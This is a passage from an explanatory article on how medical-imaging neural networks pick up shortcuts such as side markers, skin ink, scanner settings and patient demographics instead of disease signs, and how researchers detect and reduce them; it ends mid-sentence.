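The researchers also could not find the information in one place. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. A filter that kept only the finest detail produced images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays, yet networks trained on these images still predicted race well.

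In one experiment, Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with diseases distributed equally, and the AUC for race was lower than in their other experiments, at 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which would lower the score by itself, so this result does not show that the network relied on disease to predict race. They also cite another group's study of 1,296 chest X-rays, in which the AUC was 0.66, and suggest that its training method explains the low score.

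The results for ultrasound were different. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting features that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. Both the X-ray and ultrasound findings can hold, since the two kinds of image contain different information, but the general claim that "AI can see race" is too broad.

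### Acquisition settings as part of the answer

Ruling out causes one by one can miss several small ones that add up, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed that hospitals had X-rayed the patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert the same way regardless of race.

William Lotter challenged that assumption in a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper on acquisition parameters, the technical choices made in taking an X-ray, such as the view. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises Lotter's work as showing that these parameters contribute substantially to a network's ability to recognise race. Lotter also found that correcting for them reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of models to miss disease more often in some racial groups.

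The view differs slightly by race. In the X-rays tabulated in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' films were AP, the view typical of bedside X-rays, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' films. Predicting "Black" for every PA film and "White" for every AP film would give an AUC of only 0.54. The view alone cannot explain AUCs above 0.95, so acquisition is best treated as one part of the explanation.

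The same study used a generative model to exaggerate the image features that a race classifier responded to, then had experts describe the changes. As the classifier's score for "Black" rose, the bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower and the upper lungs looked smaller. A patient's position affects where the collarbones appear, and the researchers warn that the difference in lung volume may reflect social and environmental factors. The descriptions are useful leads on what the classifier detects, but none of them separates anatomy from the patient's circumstances.

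A link between race and acquisition settings can still lead to harm. A diagnostic model could learn to give lower disease scores to films taken in a certain way, and so miss more disease in whichever group has more of those films.

### Shortcut detectives

Researchers studying race prediction start with the attribute and look for its source in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with one image property, sharpness or contrast, and tests whether it alone separates the COVID-19 films in a dataset from the others.

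They first split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR at random into two equal groups. They changed the sharpness of every X-ray in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Since no X-ray showed disease and the split was random, the altered sharpness was the only thing the network could learn. They trained a second network to detect altered contrast in the same way.

Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 films from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The positive and negative films came from the same hospitals and the same months, so the researchers expected no difference in sharpness or contrast between them. On the original films, a detective should have an AUC near 0.5; otherwise it might be responding to the disease itself. The AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.56 across five network designs. When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class,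 the detectives for that property separated the classes perfectly.

They then ran the detectives on other datasets. An AUC far above or below 0.5 is a warning, because a score near 0 means the detective separates the classes almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, a public collection | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
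| BIMCV, 11 Spanish hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, several institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real and computer-generated X-rays | 0.37 | 0.05 |

A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the Wisconsin, BIMCV and MIDRC data, so the dataset clearly has a problem. A model trained on the Henry Ford films had a lower internal AUC of 0.78 but did much better on the same three external sets, scoring between 0.75 and 0.79.

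Zhang and colleagues describe the Wisconsin, BIMCV and MIDRC data as free of these shortcuts, which is slightly overstated. They treat an AUC significantly different from 0.5 as evidence of a shortcut, and MIDRC's AUC for sharpness is 0.45, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.46. That difference is too small to inflate a model's score by much.

A detective can check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, but it detects only the property its makers chose. The COVIDx model's perfect internal score is well above what either detective achieved, so the model may have used other differences as well. The detectives find confounds, and the COVIDx model's drop in performance on external data suggests that it used them as shortcuts.

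### Why reading an attribute out does not show that a model uses it

Many studies test a diagnostic model for hidden attributes with a readout, also called a probe. They freeze the trained network and replace its last layer with one trained to predict, say, race from the same internal measurements. Gichoya and colleagues recovered race from disease models this way and concluded that the models risked using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed that this conclusion does not follow from being able to recover race.

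An example with only two internal measurements, h₁ and h₂, shows why (a DenseNet-121 has 1,024 at this point). Suppose healthy patients typically have h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 in group A, and h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3 in group B, and that disease adds 1 to both measurements.

| Patient | h₁ | h₂ | Readout: h₁ − h₂ | Disease score: h₁ + h₂ | Alternative disease score: 2h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, group A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
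| Healthy, group B | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| Sick, group A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Sick, group B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 8 |

The readout identifies the group perfectly, even though the first disease score is the same for both groups. The alternative score does depend on group, and gives a healthy patient in group A nearly as high a score as a sick one in group B. The readout works equally well in both cases because it doesn't use the weights that produce the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues compare it to a medical test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity", since a failed readout is reassuring but a successful one is little evidence of whether the diagnosis depends on group.

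A readout also needs a baseline. Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on a network trained only on everyday photographs and on one with random weights. Sutariya and Petersen report that disease models encoded race about as strongly as the photograph network did, which suggests that training on disease labels added little racial information, if any. In their own 2026 experiment, a readout from a disease model trained on MIMIC-CXR predicted race with an AUC of only 0.64. Networks trained to predict race reach about 0.97, so an image can contain an attribute that the diagnostic model has largely discarded.

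### Varying or removing the attribute

To find out whether a diagnosis depends on an attribute, researchers have to vary how strongly the model encodes that attribute and measure the effect. Brown and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for this called shortcut testing. They train a series of models, each of which predicts both the disease and an attribute such as age, using mostly the same layers for both. By adjusting how the age output influences the shared layers, they make some models encode age strongly and others weakly. They compare how well each model encodes age with how unequally it performs across age groups. If the inequality grows as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using age as a shortcut, but if the inequality stays the same, the encoding is probably harmless.

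This is much better evidence than a single readout because the researchers intervene on the model, but the intervention can change other things too. Hearts tend to look larger in older patients, so a model trained to discard information about age may also discard some evidence of an enlarged heart.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed attributes instead, and compared 24 of them. They ran 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images through six frozen foundation models, which gave each image a list of measurements, X. For each attribute a, they estimated the part of X that a linear formula could predict from a, subtracted it, and trained a new classifier for each of ten findings on what remained:

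$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}(X - \hat{X}_a)$$

| Attribute | AUC for reading it out | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models relied least on the attribute that was easiest to read out. The strength of the association between an attribute and the finding in the hospital's records predicted reliance much better than ease of readout did, and explained about half of the variation. This agrees with Müller and Berens, who found that reliance on a confound grows with its association with the label.

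The small loss for race is only partly reassuring. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so a small loss shows that a classifier can do almost as well without the attribute, but the original classifier may still have used it. The subtraction also removed only what a linear formula could capture, and a small neural network could still recover race from the remaining measurements with an AUC of 0.91. A nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking for the five attributes on which they tried it, with sex and race lowest. The team tested only frozen models, but developers often continue training a foundation model on their own data, which could change what it uses.

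### Looking layer by layer

A network's final measurements do not show where in the network a feature began to affect its predictions. Boland and colleagues had earlier attached a readout to every stage of networks trained on artificially biased images. Uniform noise affected the early layers, while a small red square affected the later ones. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with real confounds in MedCLIP, a medical foundation model trained on images and report text. They froze its image network and attached 17 readouts, each trained to predict the disease from one stage.

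For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, the final readout had an AUC of 0.840 on films with a chest drain and 0.812 on films without one. Pedersen and colleagues also plotted confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. It stayed low until block 13 of 16, then rose sharply for patients with a pneumothorax. Among patients without one, confidence was higher for those with a drain. They read this as a sign that the model uses drains, since a drain, like the red square, occupies a small part of the image.

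The evidence for that reading is thin. The edge of a collapsed lung also occupies a small part of the image, so a network that found only the disease could show a late rise too. Higher confidence in healthy patients with drains could mean more false alarms or fewer, because probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5 and so count as equally confident. The gap of 0.028 between the two AUCs is also much smaller than the gaps earlier studies found in other networks.

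The drain labels are also a problem. People labelled the drains on films with a pneumothorax, but a program labelled them on the rest. The researchers looked at five images and found drains in three that the program had labelled as having none. The program may also have reported drains that weren't there, since it labelled 46% of the test films without a pneumothorax as having drains, compared with 13% of such patients in Rueckel and colleagues' Munich data.

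The team also tested for scanner effects on PadChest, where confidence in pneumothorax predictions rose at the third block, as it had for uniform noise. But one of the two scanner makers had only four positive films in the test set, and its films also had an "R" in the corner, so the researchers could not tell which kind of confound caused the rise. They recommend caution about all these results. No one has yet shown that the layer-by-layer method can identify a shortcut that wasn't planted.

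### Fairness corrections that stay behind at the first hospital

If models use race or sex as a shortcut, those that encode it most strongly should have the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. Yang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in models trained on chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to detect a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the better a model predicted demographic attributes, the more its diagnostic accuracy differed between groups.

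The team then tried two kinds of correction. One penalised a model for doing badly on its worst group, and the other forced it to discard demographic information. Both worked fairly well on new patients from Beth Israel and barely reduced overall accuracy. On data from five other hospital sources, overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the corrected models again showed large gaps between groups. Models that had discarded demographic information did slightly better on this outside data.

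A correlation across models is weaker evidence than an intervention. Kim and colleagues also found no such link between dependence on race and unequal performance. The model with the smallest racial gap in AUC (0.056) was tied for the greatest dependence on race, and removing race from the measurements narrowed the average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Neither study refutes the other, because they measured different things. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, while Kim and colleagues used frozen ones.

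Some of the inequality may come from the mix of patients in the test sets. Glocker and colleagues set the threshold so that models wrongly labelled 20% of all sick patients "no finding". Among sick Black patients, the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. Models trained on the other hospital's data showed almost the same differences. When the researchers resampled the test sets so that racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates, the rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%. But differences remained for fluid around the lungs. On the resampled MIMIC-CXR data, the model detected 80% of cases in Black patients and 85% in White patients.

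This may explain why corrections fail to transfer. A correction fitted at Beth Israel compensates for the ages, illnesses and imaging habits of the groups treated there, and another hospital has a different mix. A hospital that buys a model should therefore measure the gaps on its own patients, as Yang and colleagues advise.

### When the attribute is real information

All of this assumes that a model should ignore the attribute, which is doubtful for age. In an invented example, a shadow is five times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, and 2% of 40-year-olds and 10% of 80-year-olds have the disease. By Bayes' rule, a 40-year-old with the shadow has a 9% chance of having the disease, and an 80-year-old with the shadow has a 36% chance. A doctor or model that ignored age would misjudge the probability for both patients.

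Kim and colleagues found that chest X-ray models use age. Removing it lowered AUC by 0.012, about eight times as much as removing race did. They point out that age-related enlargement of the heart and fluid in the lungs are visible on the film. In such cases, the patient's age cannot be cleanly separated from the evidence of disease.

The argument is weaker when a doctor combines the model's score with the patient's age, because age then counts twice, as falls did in Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture study. A model that relies heavily on age will also give low scores to young people with the disease, whose doctors may already be less likely to suspect it.

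Race is less likely to be legitimate information for a model to use. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct, and its links with disease may depend on local conditions such as access to care, which vary between cities. If doctors already underdiagnose a group, a model that lowered its scores for that group would underdiagnose it too.

Removing attributes does not guarantee fairness, even when they carry medical information. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the models' AUC fell by 0.026, and the gaps between men and women and between age groups did not shrink on average.

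## Changing the image to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can test what a trained model uses by editing the image without changing the model. If replacing the letter "R" in the corner of an X-ray changes the diagnosis, the model was probably using the letter, because nothing about the patient has changed. By contrast, a readout shows what information a network contains, and removing an attribute from its measurements shows how well a retrained classifier can perform without it.

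### COVID-19 models and the markers on the film

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021) combined edits of this kind with an external test. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained DenseNet-121 networks as several developers had early in the pandemic. Their first dataset put together 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, with the X-rays in ChestX-ray14 as negative cases. In their second dataset, both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain. The COVID-19 cases were from a collection of 1,596 images made at several hospitals, and the negative cases were from PadChest.

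Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on unseen images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on its unseen images and 0.70 on the first dataset, although the team had expected a dataset from a single region to be safer. The paper describes the first drop as losing half of the predictive performance. This is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, so the networks' lead over guessing fell from 0.492 to 0.26. An article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) instead reports that accuracy fell by half, which would be a much worse result.

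The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same drop. The images from journals probably showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To see how the two classes differed, they trained a pair of generative networks (a CycleGAN). One network turned X-rays without COVID-19 into images resembling those with it, and the other did the reverse. Training rewarded each for producing images that a discriminator network could not distinguish from real ones. It also penalised the pair if translating an image to the other class and back failed to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes.

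The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also frequently added or removed the letters that mark left and right, and changed the brightness of the image borders. The changes to the markers and borders reveal confounds in the data, since the generators learned from the images and not from the classifiers. The classifiers usually assigned a translated image to its new class, so they must have used some of what the generators had altered. But the generators altered lungs and markers together, so this result alone can't show which of them the classifiers used.

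The researchers therefore edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers of a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. The scores below are log odds, the number z that a network computes before converting it to a probability.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
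|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 film given the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |
| Negative film given the COVID-19 film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Negative film with its shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | about 1 in 120 |

For each edit, DeGrave and colleagues also tried 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did. The paper's p-values, and its formula for them, imply that four of the 1,000 patches raised the negative film's score more than the marker did, and that four of the 1,000 tried for the shoulder edit had a larger effect than that edit.

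This is strong evidence that the network used the marker and the position of the shoulders in these films. But each p-value is for a single image, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses the markers changed. The positive film still scored 98.8% without its marker, so the network also used other features, in the lungs or elsewhere.

Some of those cues could also work at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained further networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and all had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on both internal and external images. Shoulder position also differed between COVID-19-positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. A COVID-19 model could use such cues to classify some external images correctly without detecting the disease.

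The team concludes that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. They reason that about half of that performance disappeared at new hospitals, and that confounds common to both datasets explain some of the rest. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external AUC of 0.76 came from sex, view or position.

Few patients are likely to have been harmed. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably used such models rarely or never, since they normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The team wants every hospital in a study to contribute both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

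### What makes an edit a fair test

Almost any edit to an image changes the score a little, so the change needs to be compared with the change from a control edit. Moving the shoulders, for instance, also covers whatever was in the corners and leaves a visible seam. The random patches in that experiment covered the same corners and also left seams, so the difference between the two changes in score is the effect of the shoulders.

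The control for the markers is a little weaker. Both scores moved towards zero, which could also happen if the swap damaged the images. The random-patch control is evidence against this, but a marker is sharper and brighter than most patches of an X-ray, so swapping one might do more damage. A stricter control would replace the marker on a positive film with one from another positive film. If the network associates one style of marker with COVID-19, that swap should hardly change the score.

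Predicting the result before making the edit also helps, because someone who tries hundreds of edits and reports the largest effect will always have something to report. DeGrave and colleagues had noticed where the shoulders sat in each class and guessed that the network was using shoulders in the top corners as a cue. They predicted that moving the shoulders would raise the COVID-19 score, and then made the edit.

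A score that stays the same is harder to interpret. Suppose the films from one ward have both a metal marker and a darker border. A network that had learned both might give the same answer when only one was removed, so removing them one at a time could wrongly suggest that it used neither. Probabilities can hide an effect too. Removing the marker from the positive film lowered its probability by barely one percentage point but reduced its odds by a factor of nearly 280.

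### The same mole with and without ink

Editing a few films shows that a feature can change a score. How many diagnoses it changes is a question for a whole test set. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, answered it for the violet ink that doctors use to mark skin before surgery. They photographed 130 moles, 23 of which were melanomas, before and after inking the skin. A neural network approved for sale in Europe then assessed the photographs. The researchers also cropped the images to remove the ink. (The counts here follow from the published percentages.)

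| Photographs | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. It was real ink on real skin, so clumsy image editing can't explain the result. Reporting only the AUC would have made the problem look minor, because the AUC fell much less than the specificity. Ink raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike, which kept much of the ranking intact but pushed many harmless moles over the threshold.

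The reason the network responded to ink is less certain. The team suggests that ink was more common in the melanoma photographs the network learned from. The experiment had no control mark, such as ink of another colour, so the network may also have reacted to any unfamiliar object near a mole. Scale bars had a similar effect in a later study by the same group. Physician's Weekly reports that four of the bars the group superimposed on images cut specificity to between 0%, where the network flagged every harmless mole, and 43.9%, without significantly changing sensitivity.

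The cropped photographs gave better results than the originals without ink, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. It also removed the surrounding skin and possibly other distractions, which means the comparison with the cropped images reflects more than the removal of ink.

### Hiding the lungs or the optic disc

A careful person can spot small additions like ink and markers. Another test, which doesn't require suspecting a particular shortcut, is to hide the part of the image where the disease should be and check whether the model can still detect it.

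In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest and five findings. They used lung outlines drawn by software to make four altered versions of each X-ray. Two versions hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them. The other two showed only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 on each altered version and on the original X-rays, then tested every network on every version.

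The network trained on complete films had an AUC of 0.86 for detecting fluid around the lungs when the lungs were hidden along their outline. When only the lungs were visible, its AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. With everything inside the rectangle around the lungs visible, its AUC was 0.91. Networks trained and tested on films with that whole rectangle hidden still had AUCs of at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia.

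A network trained on films without lungs can succeed only if the rest of the film predicts the label, so its score is evidence about the dataset, not about how an ordinary model behaves, and may reveal a confound. The score of 0.86 for the network trained on complete films suggests that an ordinary model does use that information.

The same team studied 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the size of the hollow in its centre with that of the whole disc. Networks trained and tested on complete photographs had an AUC of 0.68. The AUC rose to 0.78 with only the disc visible, and fell to 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle covering it. We would expect this pattern if the networks used the disc to detect glaucoma, as doctors do.

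When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma photographs, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network seems to have used the right part of the image but relied on the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. The enlargement also exposed a thin ring of retina that was absent from the training images, and this may have contributed to the rise.

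To check whether the films with hidden lungs still contained something a doctor could use, the team showed 75 films, some complete and some altered, to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The films with hidden lungs included 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs had been hidden.

The comparison supports the view that the networks were using something other than ordinary radiological signs, but it was uneven. The resident had to name the findings, while the networks only had to rank the films. Each network had also trained on tens of thousands of films of the kind it was tested on, whereas the resident had practised on ten images. With only one reader, the result also depends on chance and that reader's habits.

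An external test on ChestX-ray14 does not settle whether the clues outside the lungs were specific to PadChest, because the kind of image changed along with the hospital. The researchers tested the networks trained without lungs on complete films, where their AUCs were only 0.51 to 0.63. Networks trained on the lungs alone did about as badly, at 0.53 to 0.60.

### Blacked-out regions and telltale outlines

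Hiding part of an X-ray creates an image unlike any that hospitals produce. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of hiding parts of everyday photographs. When the researchers blacked out small squares, a standard network (ResNet-50) began to label the photographs as mazes and crossword puzzles. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its answers were mostly unrelated to the subject, even when the squares covered the least important parts.

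The colour of the mask can also mislead a network. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the researchers painted the bird's surroundings black. Black normally represents air on a chest X-ray, so a black mask isn't neutral there either.

This objection applies mainly to the result on lungs alone. An unfamiliar hole in the image should make a network perform worse, which could explain the AUC of 0.47, but it can't easily explain why a network did well with the lungs missing.

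One remedy is to hide an equal area elsewhere and compare the results. Another is to train the network on images with missing parts. This reduced the problem in Jain and colleagues' tests, but the retrained network is not the one researchers set out to examine. A cleaner method is possible with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token. Researchers can delete the tokens for a region instead of painting over it, which older networks don't allow because they need pixels everywhere. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually kept its original answer after they deleted tokens. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that there is no agreed best way to erase part of an image, and suggests blurring it or filling it with plausible content. With vision-language models, researchers can also remove or swap the entire image.

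A model can also score well with the lungs hidden because the outline of the hole reveals the answer. Fluid at the base of a lung blunts its lower corner, and a large heart takes up space that the left lung would otherwise fill. A hole cut exactly to the shape of the lungs preserves both signs. Deleting the tokens that cover the lungs doesn't remove these signs, because the missing patches leave a gap of the same shape.

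The rectangles hide the shape of the lungs and cover most of the heart, yet the networks trained on such films still did well. Even a rectangle may reveal a little about the lungs, since its height and width depend on the visible lungs, which fluid can shorten. Using a rectangle of the same size and position on every film would prevent this.

### Disease outside the mask and confounds inside it

Disease can extend beyond the region that a researcher has drawn. Fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall and looks white on a film, so software that outlines the dark lungs may leave it outside. That would explain much of the strange result for fluid without any shortcut, since the fluid would be missing from the images of the lungs alone, where the network failed, and still present in the images without the lungs, where it did well.

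*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) also suggests that the area near the edges of the lungs contains useful evidence. Cropping tightly around the lungs lowered the average AUC of two networks from 0.783 to 0.777 and from 0.794 to 0.786, and looser crops partly recovered performance. These differences are small, and they could come from losing signs of disease or from losing confounds. The discarded background contains both, and losing either would lower a score on an internal test.

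Hiding a larger region makes the test more convincing. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) draws one boundary around the lungs and heart together, extends it below the lungs and widens it slightly. On average, this region contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal in three collections. If a model still did well with the whole region hidden, its performance would be hard to attribute to the disease.

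A network shown only the lungs may still rely on something other than the disease. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, removed the background from 2,678 X-rays drawn from eight sources. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The score of a network trained to identify the source of each X-ray fell from 0.93 to 0.78, but it was still 0.91 for the collection that supplied most of the healthy X-rays. Removing the background had eliminated printed text and markers but left differences between sources within the lungs themselves. Zech and colleagues had found much the same when they tried to identify hospitals from small regions of an X-ray.

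### Edits by generative models

Image generators can change a chest X-ray without leaving a blank area in it. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used one to add a single disease to normal X-rays, then ran four existing models on the X-rays before and after the change. Adding one finding also raised the models' scores for others. Ark+, a recent foundation model, was the least affected of the four, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

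Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat any disease as a sign of every other disease. Part of the effect may be correct reading, because the generator often added more than it was asked for. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films edited to show fluid within the lungs, and for most other findings the figure was 35% to 50%. When the edited film does show an enlarged heart, a higher score for it is correct. Correct reading is a less likely explanation when a model's score for a hernia changes after fluid appears in the lungs.

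The team acknowledges that the generator may also leave traces that people can't see. The natural control is a film passed through the same generator with no disease requested. Without that control, an increase could come from the disease or from the processing. Both foundation models tended to report fluid in the lungs on edited films whichever disease the team had added, which is consistent with either explanation.

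In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edit chest X-rays to change the view or the patient's sex or age, and report that these edits can detect shortcut learning in a classifier. They check each edit with separate networks. When they changed the view, these networks classified 99.6% of films as the new view, but their output matched the recorded presence or absence of fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the checking networks. The rest would mean that edits meant to change only the view also changed the evidence of disease, which would undermine any conclusion about the view.

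Even with better image generators, researchers still have to decide what to edit. Xing and colleagues can vary the view because the hospital recorded it, and DeGrave and colleagues tested the shoulders because attention maps had highlighted them, though such maps may not be reliable. The CycleGAN came closer to searching without a prior guess, since it learned which differences separated the two classes. But a person still had to recognise the changes in the translated films, which is easy with a letter in the corner and much harder with a faint difference in image processing.

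## Training with a known shortcut and trying to remove it

A researcher who edits an image has to guess which feature the model uses, but one who plants a shortcut in the training data knows what to test for. The researcher chooses training images in which the disease label is correlated with some attribute, such as the patient's sex, then tests the trained model on images where that correlation is missing or reversed. A model that uses only signs of the disease should score about the same in every case. A model that uses the attribute will do worse when the correlation is missing, and may do worse than chance when it is reversed. Because the researcher knows which shortcut was planted, the same set-up can also be used to test remedies and attention maps.

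### Heart failure tied to age, sex or a blur

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. They built training sets in which heart failure coincided completely with a single attribute. In the set for age, everyone with heart failure was 63 or older and everyone else was younger. For comparison, they also trained networks on similar numbers of patients without this link. They tested all the networks on 111 patients among whom heart failure was unrelated to the attributes.

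Tying heart failure to sex lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66. When the team repeated the experiment with pneumonia on the public collections, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Tying heart failure to pacemakers did not measurably lower the AUC, but only about 5% of the patients in that training set had heart failure, so the estimate is rough.

Choosing patients so that the shortcut is linked to the disease also changes who is in the training set, which could itself lower the score. The team therefore ran a version in which the films stayed the same and only a slight blur differed between patients with and without heart failure. With the blur that was easiest to detect, the AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.82 when the blur was unrelated to the disease.

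Their remedy was to first train the network to detect pneumonia in patients among whom pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on the linked heart failure data. This raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84 for the age link and from 0.59 to 0.73 for the sex link. The improvement was partial, since the heart failure score still predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92. It also depended on the first task being free of shortcuts, and most of the benefit disappeared when the team also tied pneumonia strongly to an easily detected blur.

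### Which links a network picks up

A network will not necessarily use an attribute that is completely linked to the label. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients at Duke University to train two networks to tell image slices containing a tumour from slices without one. They examined over 100 attributes as possible confounds. When the attribute was the scanner's magnetic field strength, for instance, all the tumour slices in the training images came from scanners of one strength and all the other slices from scanners of another. The validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, had the same link, but the test images came from randomly chosen patients.

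| Attribute tied to the tumour label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image turned upside down | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

Ten repeats with different patients gave the same result for field strength and orientation. People cannot see the difference in field strength, yet the networks relied on it almost completely. Ethnicity would also have given a perfect score in training, but the networks still mostly learned to detect tumours, presumably because ethnicity is harder to identify from a breast MRI. In practice, a developer who chose a model for its near-perfect validation score would get one that had hardly learned to find tumours.

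These experiments show what a network can learn when a confound is strongly correlated with the label in its training data, but not how much a product on sale relies on one. Müller and Berens defend planting such strong correlations by pointing to similar ones in the early COVID-19 collections.

### How the remedies work

Suppose a training set has 1,000 films, half from men and half from women, and half of the films show fluid around the lungs (an effusion). Of the 500 films with an effusion, 475 are from men, and of the 500 without one, 475 are from women.

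Rebalancing shows the network the 25 women with an effusion and the 25 men without one 19 times as often as the rest. Reweighting multiplies their loss by 19 instead, which has much the same effect. Either way, sex no longer predicts the label, so a rule based on sex alone doesn't lower the training loss. The drawback is that the network sees the same 50 films again and again and may memorise them.

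An image generator can supply new examples of the rare combinations instead. Xing and colleagues made effusion correlate with the X-ray view in the training data, then added generated copies of the training films with the view changed. This reduced the model's reliance on the view without lowering the AUC. The method works only to the extent that the generator preserves the effusion when it changes the view, and it sometimes altered the effusion too.

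Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict sex from the network's internal measurements. The training program adjusts the adversary to predict sex better, and adjusts the rest of the network to predict the disease better and make the adversary fail. The network's loss is

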